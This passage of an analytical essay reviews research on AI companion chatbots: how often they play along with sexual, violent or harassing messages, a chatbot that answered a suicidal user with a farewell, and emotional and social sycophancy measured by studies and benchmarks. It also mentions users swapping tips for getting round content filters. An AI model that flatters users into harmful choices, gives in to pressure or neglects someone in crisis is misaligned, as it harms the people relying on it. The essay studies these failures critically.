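The 26.78% figure is almost certainly not the share of all companion chats with such content, since users tend to post extreme chats. Studies of what users write about in companion forums give a different impression. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) collected 5,504 posts from eight companion communities in July 2026 and used three language models to classify them. The main topic of 970 posts was the user's relationship with their own chatbot. Of these, 452 were about companionship, 445 about romance, and only 73 (7.5%) about sexual role-play.

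That is close to the 7.93% of Reddit conversations with flagged sexual content, but the match is a coincidence, because one figure counts chats and the other counts posts about relationships. As Fabes points out, forum rules may prohibit explicit posts, and people may prefer not to discuss their sex lives with strangers. Each post also had only one main topic, so a post about companionship that mentioned sex counted as companionship. His search terms, which included "soulmate" and "I love", probably skewed the sample towards romance as well. The 7.5% therefore suggests that people rarely post mainly about sex, but it doesn't measure how often they engage in sexual role-play.

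Fabes summarises an earlier study by Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi of more than 3,300 posts by people who said they had a romantic AI companion. Most posts concerned technical problems, the company's rules, or unwanted and disturbing behaviour by the chatbot. Only 6% were explicitly positive about the intimate relationship.

### How often chatbots play along

Chu and colleagues paired each flagged message with the chatbot's reply and used GPT-4.1 to sort the replies into five categories. The categories, adapted from earlier research on how conversational assistants answer sexual harassment, were playing along or flirting, scolding or retaliating, refusing politely or with humour, claiming not to know, and giving no coherent answer.

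Chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. They refused or deflected less than 10% of the time. For messages about self-harm, polite refusals rose to about 12%, and about 27% of replies were incoherent or didn't answer the message.

These rates would be alarming if a play-along reply always meant that the chatbot approved of real abuse, but they depend on a labeller that often made mistakes. When two people classified 100 randomly chosen replies, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy was 61.3%. (That can't be a fraction of exactly 100 replies, so it presumably leaves some out, such as those on which the annotators disagreed.) The effect on the play-along rate depends on which mistakes GPT-4.1 made. Consider two invented cases:

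| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replies that really play along | 50% | 75% |
| Share of those that the model labels correctly | 80% | 75% |
| Other replies that it wrongly labels as playing along | 50% | 35% |
| Play-along rate that it reports | 65% | 65% |

Both cases are compatible with an overall accuracy of 61.3%. At a reported rate of 65%, the true rate would be only about 26% if every error were a false play-along label. This most extreme case is very unlikely, but without a breakdown of the errors, the published rates are rough estimates. The low refusal rate is also a rough estimate, since a few refusals that GPT-4.1 mistook for play-along replies could change it substantially.

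Some of these errors may come from the categories themselves. In one example from the paper, the user says his character has killed the family of the chatbot's character, and the chatbot's character replies with outrage. The reply plays along with the scene but also condemns what the user's character did, so two sensible annotators could easily disagree about how to label it.

Harassment is probably affected most. If chatbots played along with 45% of harassing messages and refused fewer than 10%, at least 45% of replies were scolding, retaliation, claims not to know or incoherent answers. A character who shouts back at an insult is hardly encouraging it, though the exchange may still get nastier.

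The categories suit self-harm even less well because they don't include replies that express concern, ask whether the user is safe or suggest where to get help. A polite refusal is a reasonable response to a sexual request, but it could feel like a rejection to someone who has just mentioned suicide. In a much worse example from the paper, a user wrote that they would try to end their life that night, and the chatbot answered only with a farewell.

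One example can't show how often this happened, and self-harm was by far the rarest category. Newer systems may handle the most obvious cases better, since Replika gave no harmful replies to active suicidal thoughts in Juneja and Lomidze's simulations.

### Positive emotion in explicit exchanges

A chatbot can play along without expressing positive emotion. For example, it can continue a violent scene by writing that its character is terrified, and GPT-4.1 might still label the reply as playing along. To show that chatbots amplify positive emotion in explicit exchanges, researchers would have to measure the emotion in those replies separately.

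The November 2025 version reports play-along replies to flagged messages and emotional mirroring across the corpus, but it doesn't test emotion in explicit messages alone. The corpus-wide results can't show whether mirroring also occurs in explicit exchanges. After a joyful message, joy in the chatbot's replies rose 0.084 above its average. If 27% of those replies came from conversations with flagged content and showed no rise, a rise of 0.115 in the remaining 73% would give the same overall result, because 0.73 × 0.115 is about 0.084.

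Joyful messages probably come from the milder conversations. Chu and colleagues compared emotion scores with moderation scores in users' emotional messages and found that strong positive emotion was associated with less flagged content. The messages that provided the most evidence that chatbots amplify joy and love were therefore less likely than others to be violent or abusive. Replies to explicit messages could still be unusually joyful, but the published evidence does not establish this.

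The June version came closer to testing whether chatbots mirror explicit content. Chatbots tended to become more explicit when users did, although by much less. A one-point increase in the user's score for sexual content was associated with a 0.209-point increase in the reply's score, and for harassment the increase was 0.116. If a user's sexual content score rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the reply's score would be expected to rise by about 0.17. These results don't show whether the chatbots also became happier or more affectionate.

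A regression could test the claim directly. Let F be 1 if the user's message is flagged and 0 if it isn't:

$$s_{\text{joy}}^{\text{chatbot}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{\text{joy}}^{\text{user}} + \beta_2 F + \beta_3 F s_{\text{joy}}^{\text{user}} + \varepsilon$$

β₁ measures how closely the chatbot's joy follows the user's in unflagged exchanges, and β₁ + β₃ measures the same in flagged ones. If that sum is clearly positive, the chatbot mirrors joy in flagged exchanges too. If β₂ is positive, a flagged message gets a more joyful reply than an unflagged one even when the user expresses no joy, which would be the more worrying finding. Researchers would need to test sexual, violent and harassing messages separately, because an affectionate reply is unremarkable in an erotic scene that an adult chose but less so after a string of insults.

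Of the 73 posts about sexual role-play that Fabes classified, 20 (about 27%) were positive, 17 were negative, 9 were mixed and 27 expressed no emotion. By comparison, 37% of posts about companionship and 38% of those about romance were positive. The difference is uncertain with only 73 posts, but they give no sign that users feel especially positive about sexual role-play afterwards.

### Polite enabler or co-writer

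Chu and colleagues call the chatbot a "polite enabler" because it keeps its own language pleasant while going along with the user's transgression. They cite the play-along replies, the contrast between users' coarse words and chatbots' affectionate ones, and the finding that chatbots didn't match users' style more closely when users became emotional. They worry that warm replies reward abusive behaviour, and that users who get used to this will treat people worse.

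Lerman and Chu presented the earlier version of the study to general readers in *Artificial Intimacy*. In their introduction, the editors summarize the findings in much the same way, writing that chatbots indulge and reinforce whatever the user seeks.

The "polite" part of this reading is doubtful because, in the June version, chatbots' average scores for harassment, sexual content and hate did not differ significantly from users' scores. A chatbot may swear less than its user and still write as much text that the moderation classifier rates as abusive. The study also didn't follow any users over time, so it provides no evidence on whether they later treated people differently.

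A simpler explanation for many play-along replies is that the chatbot was helping to write a story. If a user plays a dragon and the chatbot plays a knight, the story will probably include violence, and the chatbot would spoil the game if it kept objecting.

Research suggests that stories of this kind are common on Character.AI. Kieserman and colleagues collected descriptions of 5,761,412 chatbots between April and August 2025. They coded 1,468 of the most popular ones and a random sample of 1,000.

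| What the description establishes | Popular chatbots | Random sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Character from an existing fictional world or fandom | 39% | 57% |

Many of these chatbots play mafia bosses, bullies or kidnappers in plots that resemble popular romantic fiction. The violence was more often directed at the user's character than at the chatbot's, almost the reverse of the Reddit study, where the main concern is users abusing chatbots. This also makes it less clear whether the chatbot is playing along with the user or the user with the chatbot. Chats on Character.AI usually open with a greeting that the chatbot's creator wrote, so the first threat may come from the creator, who isn't part of the conversation.

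The descriptions are limited because they record what creators wanted, not what the chatbots wrote. Kieserman and colleagues also found that the language was not overly graphic, so a chatbot they coded as violent might not produce text that a moderation classifier would flag.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify 22,374 posts made on Character.AI's main forum from October 2022 to March 2025. "Violence play", in which users simulate fights or abuse to feel powerful, appeared in 1,254 posts, or 15% of those that gave a motivation for using the service and 5.6% of all posts.

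The 5.6% figure for violence play may be too high. In a test on 400 posts, GPT-4o-mini found a motivation in 134, but the human coders found one in only 86. If it overcounted violence play to the same degree, the share would be closer to 3.6%.

In the posts that Ma and colleagues describe, many users also directed the story. They edited the chatbot's replies, deleted messages that went wrong, and asked one another how to keep a story suitable for children. One user explained that you can tell a chatbot mid-scene to stop doing something, then delete the instruction so that the story still reads smoothly. Someone who does this clearly knows that it's a story and has some control over where it goes.

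Emotional support, including help with mental health problems, also appeared in the same forum, in 28.55% of the posts that gave a motivation, nearly twice as many as violence play. Some people combine the two. A user in the study by Kieserman and colleagues described acting out situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, because the chatbot couldn't hurt them or be hurt, and considered this an important part of recovery. A screenshot of such an exchange would look disturbing, and the user's account is the only reason to think otherwise.

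Chu and colleagues also examined how other forum members responded to posts with flagged content. The largest theme in the comments was humour and entertainment, which accounted for over a quarter of the topics. The researchers conclude that the jokes normalise toxic relationships. But we would also expect jokes if most of the posts were absurd role-play shared for a laugh, so they don't help much in deciding between the two readings.

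Fiction can't explain all of these exchanges. The simulated users in Juneja and Lomidze's study presented their risky plans as real, yet Replika often encouraged them. The chatbot that said goodbye to a suicidal user may have responded to the message as part of a story, but the mistake would be just as dangerous.

An experiment could separate the readings better than more screenshots could. Researchers could write pairs of messages with the same violent content and similar moderation scores, one as part of a story and one as a statement about the user's life. They could then compare how often the chatbot plays along:

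$$D = P(\text{plays along} \mid \text{story}) - P(\text{plays along} \mid \text{real life})$$

A co-writer should have a large D, because it continues the pirate's threat but responds with concern to the man who threatens his neighbour. An enabler should have a D near zero, because both its rates are high. A chatbot that refuses everything would also have a D near zero, so researchers would have to report both rates as well as D.

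Researchers could also test how a chatbot responds when a user, halfway through a violent or sexual scene, writes out of character that she is upset and wants to stop. If the chatbot drops the scene and asks how she is, it can evidently distinguish her real distress from the story. If it makes her distress part of the plot, the explanation that it is co-writing fiction offers little reassurance.

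For existing chats, a short note from the user about whether the exchange was a game would help annotators judge the chatbot's reply in light of what the user intended.

### Sexual advances that users did not ask for

The figures on how often chatbots play along start from a flagged message by the user, so they don't measure how often a chatbot introduces sex unprompted. The counts of which speaker crossed the threshold first are more relevant, but they don't show whether users welcomed it when the chatbot went first.

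Kieserman and colleagues looked for complaints in 2,078 Reddit posts by Character.AI users. A small group wrote that chatbots turned conversations sexual or romantic too often and too easily. Some found this annoying or bad for the story. One user wanted a chatbot to fall in love with them, but not to propose marriage after a single compliment. Others were disturbed, especially when a chatbot playing a parent or child in a family scene began to flirt. One person, who found descriptions of sexual assault distressing, posted a warning with a screenshot of the chatbot describing coercive sex.

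Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Filters that cut off a reply halfway or blocked a kiss or a cuddle frustrated users, who exchanged tips for getting round them. The two kinds of complaint show that both problems exist, but they are a poor guide to how many users have each. Someone who leaves the service after an unwanted advance may never post about it, while people who want more explicit content have a reason to visit a forum where others share workarounds.

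Some of a chatbot's advances may come from the description its creator wrote. A chatbot described as "flirty" may flirt with everyone, including someone who only wanted a detective story. Kieserman and colleagues found that even some family characters had suggestive details in their descriptions. Some users blamed the company, while others suspected an inexperienced creator or asked what the user had done to provoke the chatbot. Many also believed that chatbots learn sexual behavior from other people's conversations, though the researchers didn't test this.

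Sexual advances are the clearest case in which the user's emotions should matter. If the user writes that she is uncomfortable and the chatbot continues affectionately, its reply may score high for love and joy even though it ignores her discomfort. Chu and colleagues' comparison of average positivity would count such a reply in the chatbot's favour. To detect the problem, researchers would have to find exchanges in which the user objects and measure how often the chatbot stops.

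### Company rules on erotic content and minors

Companies have both tightened and loosened their rules. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Many users were distraught, and the company began restoring the feature within weeks. The Reddit corpus includes chats from before, during and after the removal, so how often Replika played along in those chats may not accurately reflect its behavior under any one set of rules.

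Character.AI tightened its restrictions on sexual content over several years. It allowed users as young as 13 until late October 2025, when it announced that it would bar everyone under 18. Kieserman and colleagues note that it has since restricted access for younger users. This change is important because the Reddit chats all date from a time when 13-year-olds could legitimately use the service. How well the age restriction protects minors depends on how well the company checks ages, and it does not address adults who create sexual scenes with child characters.

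Kieserman and colleagues found that Character.AI's filters were inconsistent. The service screens chatbot descriptions for banned words, but the researchers still found a chatbot whose description called it a paedophile. They reported it, and it was still there several months later. Users also found that the service might block a kiss in conversation but allow degrading remarks about someone's sex or disability.

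Stricter filters would reduce some of these problems and make others worse. NYU Tandon's account of the research, *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, points out that content that is inappropriate in one context may be what a user wants in another. Kieserman and colleagues also warn that adults who want erotic role-play may move to less regulated services if mainstream ones prohibit it.

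One proposal is to let users hide chatbots designed for intimacy, and to label chatbots with content tags and warnings like those on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. This would help someone who wants a detective story avoid a chatbot written as a jealous boyfriend. Tags would help less if the model made a harmless character sexual, because they describe what the creator intended. People can also overlook warnings, and tagging doesn't establish whether a user is a minor.

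## Emotional sycophancy and how it differs from empathy

A chatbot's reply can comply with every content rule and still encourage someone to do something foolish. For example, no filter will block "I'm so excited for you!" as a reply to a user who writes that she has bet her savings on a horse. Chu and colleagues use the term emotional sycophancy for mirroring and validating a user's emotions without constraint, even when this may harm the user. They present it as the emotional counterpart of the sycophancy that other researchers have found in language models. But a kind friend also responds to emotion with emotion, so the term is only useful if we can distinguish emotional sycophancy from empathy.

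### Sycophancy about facts, people and feelings

The simplest kind of sycophancy is agreeing with a false statement. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the user said so. Researchers can detect this kind by checking the chatbot's response against a known answer.

Social sycophancy is harder to check. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) defines it as excessive affirmation of the users themselves, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If a user writes that he thinks he did something wrong, for example, the model might reply that he did what was right for him.

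Du and colleagues call emotional sycophancy "affective sycophancy" and describe it as uncritically mirroring or reinforcing the user's emotional state, for example by escalating indignation or affirming despair.

Suppose a man has been drinking at a party, and a friend takes his car keys. He shouts at her, goes home and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot could be sycophantic in all three ways, and in each case it could be empathetic instead:

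| What he writes | Sycophantic reply | Empathetic reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two pints never put anyone over the limit (a false fact) | "That's right, two pints is always fine." | "I can see why you felt all right to drive, but two pints is too much for some people." |
| He was right to shout at her (his conduct) | "Good for you for standing up for yourself." | "That must have been embarrassing. I still think you owe her an apology." |
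| He is still furious (his feeling) | "I'm furious too. How dare she?" | "You sound really angry. What bothered you most?" |

Du and colleagues define empathy as taking another person's perspective and resonating with or validating their feelings. They distinguish it from sycophancy largely by motive, since a human flatterer wants something in return. But as they point out, AI systems have no such conscious goals or self-interest, so we can't use motive to identify which of a chatbot's replies are sycophantic.

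*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of himself, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less truthful, less independent or less willing to correct him. The rule doesn't depend on motive, and warmth and empathy alone don't count as sycophancy. If a man complains about a friend, "You sound really angry" is harmless by this rule, while "How dare she?" is sycophantic because it gives him a worse understanding of what she did. The researchers have tried the rule on only 48 items, so it is unclear how reliably annotators could apply it to real chats.

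If we accept this rule, the emotion scores from the Reddit chats can't establish sycophancy by themselves. They can show that a reply shifted towards the emotion a user expressed, but not whether the reply became less honest.

### From mirroring to sycophancy

Chu and colleagues don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it seems to rely on these steps:

1. Social chatbots match the emotions that users express.
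2. A matching reply conveys approval.
3. Chatbots give this approval whether or not it is warranted.
4. Giving approval whether or not it is warranted is sycophantic, so these chatbots are emotionally sycophantic.

Four cases help test the argument. One user is grieving for his dog. Another is delighted with her bet on a horse. A third is angry with a friend who was right. The fourth is writing a story in which a pirate gloats about sinking a rival's ship.

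| Case | What a matching reply would convey | Would that be warranted? | Would the reply be sycophantic? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grief for a dog | The loss is worth grieving over | Yes | No |
| Delight at a reckless bet | The bet is a good idea | No | Yes |
| Anger at a friend who was right | The friend behaved badly | No | Yes |
| A villain's glee | Nothing about the user's real life | The question doesn't arise | No, unless he means it |

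A chatbot that mirrored every emotion would be sycophantic in only two of these cases. Its reply to the grieving man would be fine, but the chatbot would have matched his emotion just as readily if that emotion had been unwarranted. To tell whether a chatbot is sycophantic in general, we therefore need to know how it responds to unwarranted emotions.

### What the chatbots match

The argument's best-supported claim is that chatbots match users' emotions, but they match some emotions much more than others. In the Reddit chats, a joyful message raised the joy in the chatbot's reply more than four times as much as an angry message raised the anger in the reply. A chatbot would therefore be more likely to mirror the emotion of the woman with the bet than that of the man from the party.

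Chatbots responded to sad messages with more optimism as well as more sadness, so the grieving man would probably get some consolation too. A chatbot playing the pirate's rival could write the part well without mirroring the pirate's glee, because the rival should be horrified by it.

Chu and colleagues write that chatbots' tendency to be less positive when users express negative emotions suggests "strategies beyond sycophancy". This tendency is evidence against constant cheerful flattery, but much weaker evidence against emotional sycophancy as they define it, because a chatbot that mirrored sadness without constraint would also become less cheerful.

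The rise in optimism after sadness is harder to reconcile with their definition, as is the finding that chatbots were less angry and disgusted than users on average. Both suggest that something constrains the mirroring. But a calm reply can be as sycophantic as an angry one. If the chatbot writes, "I understand. She had no right to do that," the reply might score close to zero for anger while endorsing the man's view of his friend.

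### Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing it

The main objection to the argument is that matching someone's emotion need not convey approval. We can acknowledge a feeling without endorsing the belief behind it or what the person did because of the feeling. Therapists and parents of small children do this all the time.

Someone could reply to the man from the party with "You sound furious," which names his anger, "I'm furious too," which shares it, or "Anyone would be furious," which justifies it. Naming his anger leaves open whether his friend did anything wrong, while justifying it implies that the friend did. Sharing it is somewhere in between, but most people would probably assume that someone who is angry on their behalf is also on their side. An emotion classifier could easily score all three replies high for anger.

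Du and colleagues' example of affective sycophancy seems to blur this distinction. A user is so angry with a colleague that she could scream, and the chatbot replies that she is absolutely right to be that angry. The researchers write that the reply amplifies her emotion without reinforcing a distorted belief. But telling her that she is right to be so angry makes a judgement about the colleague that could be false.

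It is harder to share someone's delight in a plan without approving of the plan. If people learn what a listener thinks of their news from the listener's enthusiasm, as Gable and colleagues suggested, the woman will take "I'm so excited for you!" to mean that the chatbot thinks well of her bet. The man whose dog died isn't planning anything, so the chatbot can share his grief without approving of a plan. The objection is therefore stronger for grief, and for anger that the chatbot only names, than for shared excitement about a decision that someone can still reverse.

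People may also take consistently empathetic and validating replies as agreement, even when a careful reading shows that the chatbot didn't agree, as Kelley and Riedl (2026) warn in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. The worry is reasonable, but they raise it as a limitation of their study and didn't test it.

Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing it. They asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four personal conflicts in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum. The researchers also made some replies warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like.

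Participants who read an affirming reply rated themselves 2.07 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of about 62%. They were also about 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The warm style didn't significantly change either outcome or the effect of affirmation on them.

This supports the objection, because people evidently didn't treat friendly wording as a judgment of their conduct. However, they read only one reply, about an imagined conflict, and a generally warm style is different from sharing someone's anger. A user who has talked to the same affectionate companion for a year may also take its warmth more personally.

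Chatbots can also convey approval without matching the user's emotion. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions were unconventional but seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply excuses a two-year lie in a calm, almost academic tone, so an emotion classifier would probably detect very little emotion in it.

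### Whether approval depends on the facts

In the same study, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 language models affirmed what users had done. The models included GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, along with open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another language model labelled each reply, and the researchers calculated

$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that explicitly affirm the action}}{\text{replies that explicitly affirm it or explicitly decline to}}$$

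They used three sets of messages:

| Messages | Number | Average endorsement rate of models | Human rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the forum judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | Not given |

The study's best-known figure is that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans do. This seems to be a difference in percentage points. The researchers selected posts in which the forum never took the user's side, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. The differences were 51 points on those posts and 48 on the general requests, which average to roughly 49. The 87% in the table assumes the same reading, since it is the human rate of 39% plus 48 points.

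The rates also leave out the many replies that took no clear position. For the harmful actions, the typical model gave an explicit verdict on only about 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. If it affirmed 47% of those, it explicitly affirmed about 10% of all the harmful actions. That figure is less alarming, but a reply that helps someone forge a signature without comment is hardly better than one that approves.

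Models affirmed users much less often when the action was harmful than when users asked for general advice. The two sets of messages differ in many ways, so the gap isn't a precise measurement, but it suggests that approval depends partly on the facts. These models therefore approve far too often when approval isn't warranted, but the claim that they approve whether or not it is warranted is too strong.

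Companion chatbots may be worse, given how often they played along in the Reddit chats and how often Replika encouraged simulated users' risky plans.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how unwarranted approval affects people. In one experiment with 801 participants, they told some that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic version raised their sense of being in the right by about 25% and reduced their willingness to make amends by about 10%. These effects are smaller than those for imagined conflicts, perhaps because people already have firm opinions about their own quarrels.

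An earlier version of the study, with the same title, offers a possible explanation. The sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). If this is how sycophancy works, the most damaging feature of a bad reply to the man from the party may be that it does not address why his friend took the keys.

People seem to have trouble noticing sycophancy. According to Stanford, participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better, which gives companies a reason to keep them.

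### When the model knows how the user feels

These results concern approval of what people do, so they don't show whether emotion makes approval more likely. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They gave seven models 200 posts from the same Reddit forum, presenting each post in two ways. One prompt asked the model to comment on the actions of "the narrator", an unspecified third party. The other presented the post as a message from the user, with no further instructions. GPT-4.1 then labelled whether each reply implied that the person had done something wrong.

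Models often found the narrator at fault but not the user. Among posts where a model had found the narrator at fault, the share where it did not find the user at fault ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3 across the seven models. Models found the user but not the narrator at fault much less often.

However, the two prompts differed both in whose actions they described and in whether they asked the model for an evaluation, which only one did. A reply that only consoled the user would also count as finding no fault. Some of the gap may therefore arise because models evaluate people less when they aren't asked to, although people who post on this forum generally want a verdict.

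The researchers' comparison of moods doesn't have this problem, because they kept the user's message the same and added a line to the model's instructions saying which of seven moods the user had been in lately. On average, models were 12.9 percentage points more likely to drop a criticism they had made of the narrator when the user was described as lonely, 10.3 points when distressed and 7.8 points when joyful. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points. Claude was among the least sensitive when the mood was given in its instructions, but the increase was 16 points when users said in the conversation that they were distressed.

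These moods had nothing to do with the conflicts in the posts. If the man from the party has been lonely all month, that doesn't make his friend any less right about the keys. It might be a good reason to wait a day before saying so, as many friends would. Because Li and colleagues looked at only one reply per post, they couldn't tell whether a model would have offered its criticism later or not at all.

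Joy had the smallest effect of the seven moods, but its effect was still more than half that of loneliness. So the models may be responding partly to any mention of feelings, not only to signs that the user is vulnerable.

The researchers ran the same test on 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. The models rarely switched from disagreement to agreement, even when the user was upset. More often they stopped taking a position, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. When the user was angry, GPT-4o became 63 percentage points more likely to drop a disagreement in this way. This probably represents about 24 posts out of 38, because GPT-4o had disagreed with fewer than one in ten of the posts to begin with. The Reddit tests for mirroring would not detect evasive replies, because a model can avoid the subject without expressing the user's emotion.

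### Warmth and independent judgement

Training a model to be warm may make it more sycophantic. Li and colleagues cite an experiment, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). On factual questions, models became less accurate and agreed more with users' false beliefs when users expressed sadness or gave other interpersonal cues. The effect was larger in models trained to be warm.

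Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style made no significant difference, but they studied how readers respond to a warm reply, while Ibrahim and colleagues studied what models write after training for warmth. Both results could easily be true, because a warm reply can be honest even if training a model to write warmly makes dishonest replies more common.

This matters for companion chatbots because warmth is much of what they offer. Still, answering trivia for a sad user is different from discussing his quarrel with a friend, and a service that gets its warmth from a persona prompt instead of further training may not have the same problem.

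Kelley and Riedl found that emotional validation and agreement can also diverge, so that one increases while the other decreases. They distinguish affective alignment (validation, empathy and tone) from epistemic alignment (adopting the user's beliefs and giving way when challenged). They asked nine models the same questions with and without a short description of an invented user, including age, education and personality. GPT-4o-mini compared the two replies. If the description made no difference, the reply written with it would be chosen in about 50% of the comparisons.

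| Personalised reply judged higher on | Personal advice | Reddit conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging or deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepting the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% |

When users wanted personal advice, personalised replies were more validating but also more likely to challenge how the user had described the problem. For the Reddit conflicts, personalisation increased validation without consistently changing whom the models blamed. These results are strong evidence that a chatbot can validate feelings without giving up its independence. They don't show that the extra validation was appropriate, because the comparisons record only which reply was more validating.

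When a user challenged the model's position in a debate, however, the personalised reply was more open to the user's view in 72.6% of comparisons. The researchers also ran longer debates of ten rounds, with only one model. Describing the opponent to it didn't significantly increase how often it changed sides, but it changed sides more often when the opponent's arguments drew on personal experience. Kelley and Riedl interpret this as sycophancy, but personal experience can also be evidence that might change a reasonable person's mind.

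One experiment suggests that models become more critical as advisers and more accommodating as peers. A companion that plays a friend or partner is probably closer to a peer, which would be a reason for concern. However, the invented users were random combinations of traits with no shared past, so the experiment is weak evidence about a chatbot that remembers months of conversation.

### Scoring sycophancy without penalising empathy

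If a test counts all warmth as sycophancy, developers can most easily improve their results by making the model colder. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, make this criticism of ELEPHANT, an earlier benchmark that includes emotional validation among its signs of sycophancy. Their own benchmark scores each conversation separately for sycophancy and for calibrated validation, which means acknowledging what the user feels without exaggerating it or overriding the user's choices.

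The main example is a team leader who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects he did it on purpose. A model can fail on validation by ignoring her frustration, or on sycophancy by agreeing without evidence that the colleague acted deliberately. Calling her "traumatised" would also be a validation failure, because it exaggerates what she described. To detect empty sympathy, the judge checks whether the reply would still address the person who wrote the message if its warm words were removed.

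The benchmark has 500 scenarios, 390 for sycophancy and 110 for validation. In each one, a language model plays a user who sends five messages and reacts to the replies, often by pushing back. Another model scores the whole conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight recent models with an ordinary prompt and with one that told them to prioritise accuracy. They also tried a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth on four of the models, including these two:

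| Model and prompt | Sycophancy failures | Validation failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

With the accuracy prompt, models became much less sycophantic but ignored or distorted users' feelings more often. A benchmark that measured only sycophancy would have shown only the improvement. The combined prompt avoided most of this problem, so models can be considerably more honest without becoming cold. It didn't reduce sycophancy as much as the accuracy prompt did, and the researchers had tuned it by hand to do well on their scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

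The failure rates don't estimate how often these models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers made the benchmark harder by writing two versions of each scenario and preferring the one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. That model is also one of the eight they tested, so its failure rate of 42.3% is probably too high compared with the others.

About 94% of the sycophancy failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply. The most common failure was giving in to pressure when the user had offered no new reason, which happened in about a third of the sycophancy scenarios with the ordinary prompt. If companion chatbots behave similarly, a screenshot of an opening exchange would not show most such failures.

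### Changing the facts while keeping the emotion

The Reddit data can't show whether chatbots withhold approval when an emotion is unwarranted. A screenshot may show that a man is furious with his friend, but it usually doesn't show whether his anger is justified. Users with good news and users with reckless plans also write differently, so their wording could explain a difference in the replies they get.

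An experiment could keep the emotion the same and change only whether it is warranted. Suppose two users write, "I've just moved all my savings and I can't stop smiling!" One has put the money into a sensible pension and the other has bet it on a horse. Researchers would also keep the persona and earlier conversation the same, and annotators would record separately whether each reply acknowledges the user's delight and whether it approves of the plan. The quantity of interest is

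$$W = P(\text{approves} \mid \text{warranted}) - P(\text{approves} \mid \text{unwarranted})$$

With invented results, three chatbots might compare like this:

| Chatbot | Acknowledges delight | Approves of pension | Approves of bet | W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic | 95% | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Cold | 10% | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |
| Empathetic | 95% | 90% | 5% | 0.85 |

The sycophantic chatbot has a W near zero because it approves of almost anything. Researchers can't use W to tell the cold chatbot from the empathetic one, so they also need to record whether the reply acknowledges the user's feeling.

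Li and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the user's conduct the same and changing the mood. FIGS comes closer, because its rules cover both a user who insists without new evidence and one who produces some. The team leader, for example, might simply demand that the model take her side, or she might find a message in which the colleague admits he missed the deadline deliberately. No model broke the rule about changing its position when the evidence changed in any of the main tests. But when the new evidence favours the user, as that message would, a model that agrees with everyone would also pass. The benchmark's scenarios also differ in their people and details, so they aren't matched pairs.

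Anger would be harder to test than delight because the chatbot gets only one side of a quarrel. If the man from the party leaves out how much he drank, even a good friend might take his side. The researchers would have to put that fact in his message, for example by having him mention five pints in one version and none in the other. They would also need a separate label for replies that ask what happened before taking a side, since asking is often the best response to an angry person and is neither approval nor disapproval.

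## Whether designing for engagement explains the pattern

A common explanation for emotional mirroring and validation is that they keep people using the product. It relies on three premises:

1. Companies gain when people use their chatbots more.
2. People use a chatbot more when it mirrors and heightens their emotions.
3. Companies train their models, or choose between versions of a product, in ways that favour replies that increase use.

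If all these premises are true, a company could end up with an emotionally sycophantic chatbot, one that validates feelings without constraint, even if nobody there wanted it. But a company could also train successfully for longer chats and find that jokes or cliffhangers prolong them more than sympathy does, so each premise needs its own evidence.

### What companies gain from longer use

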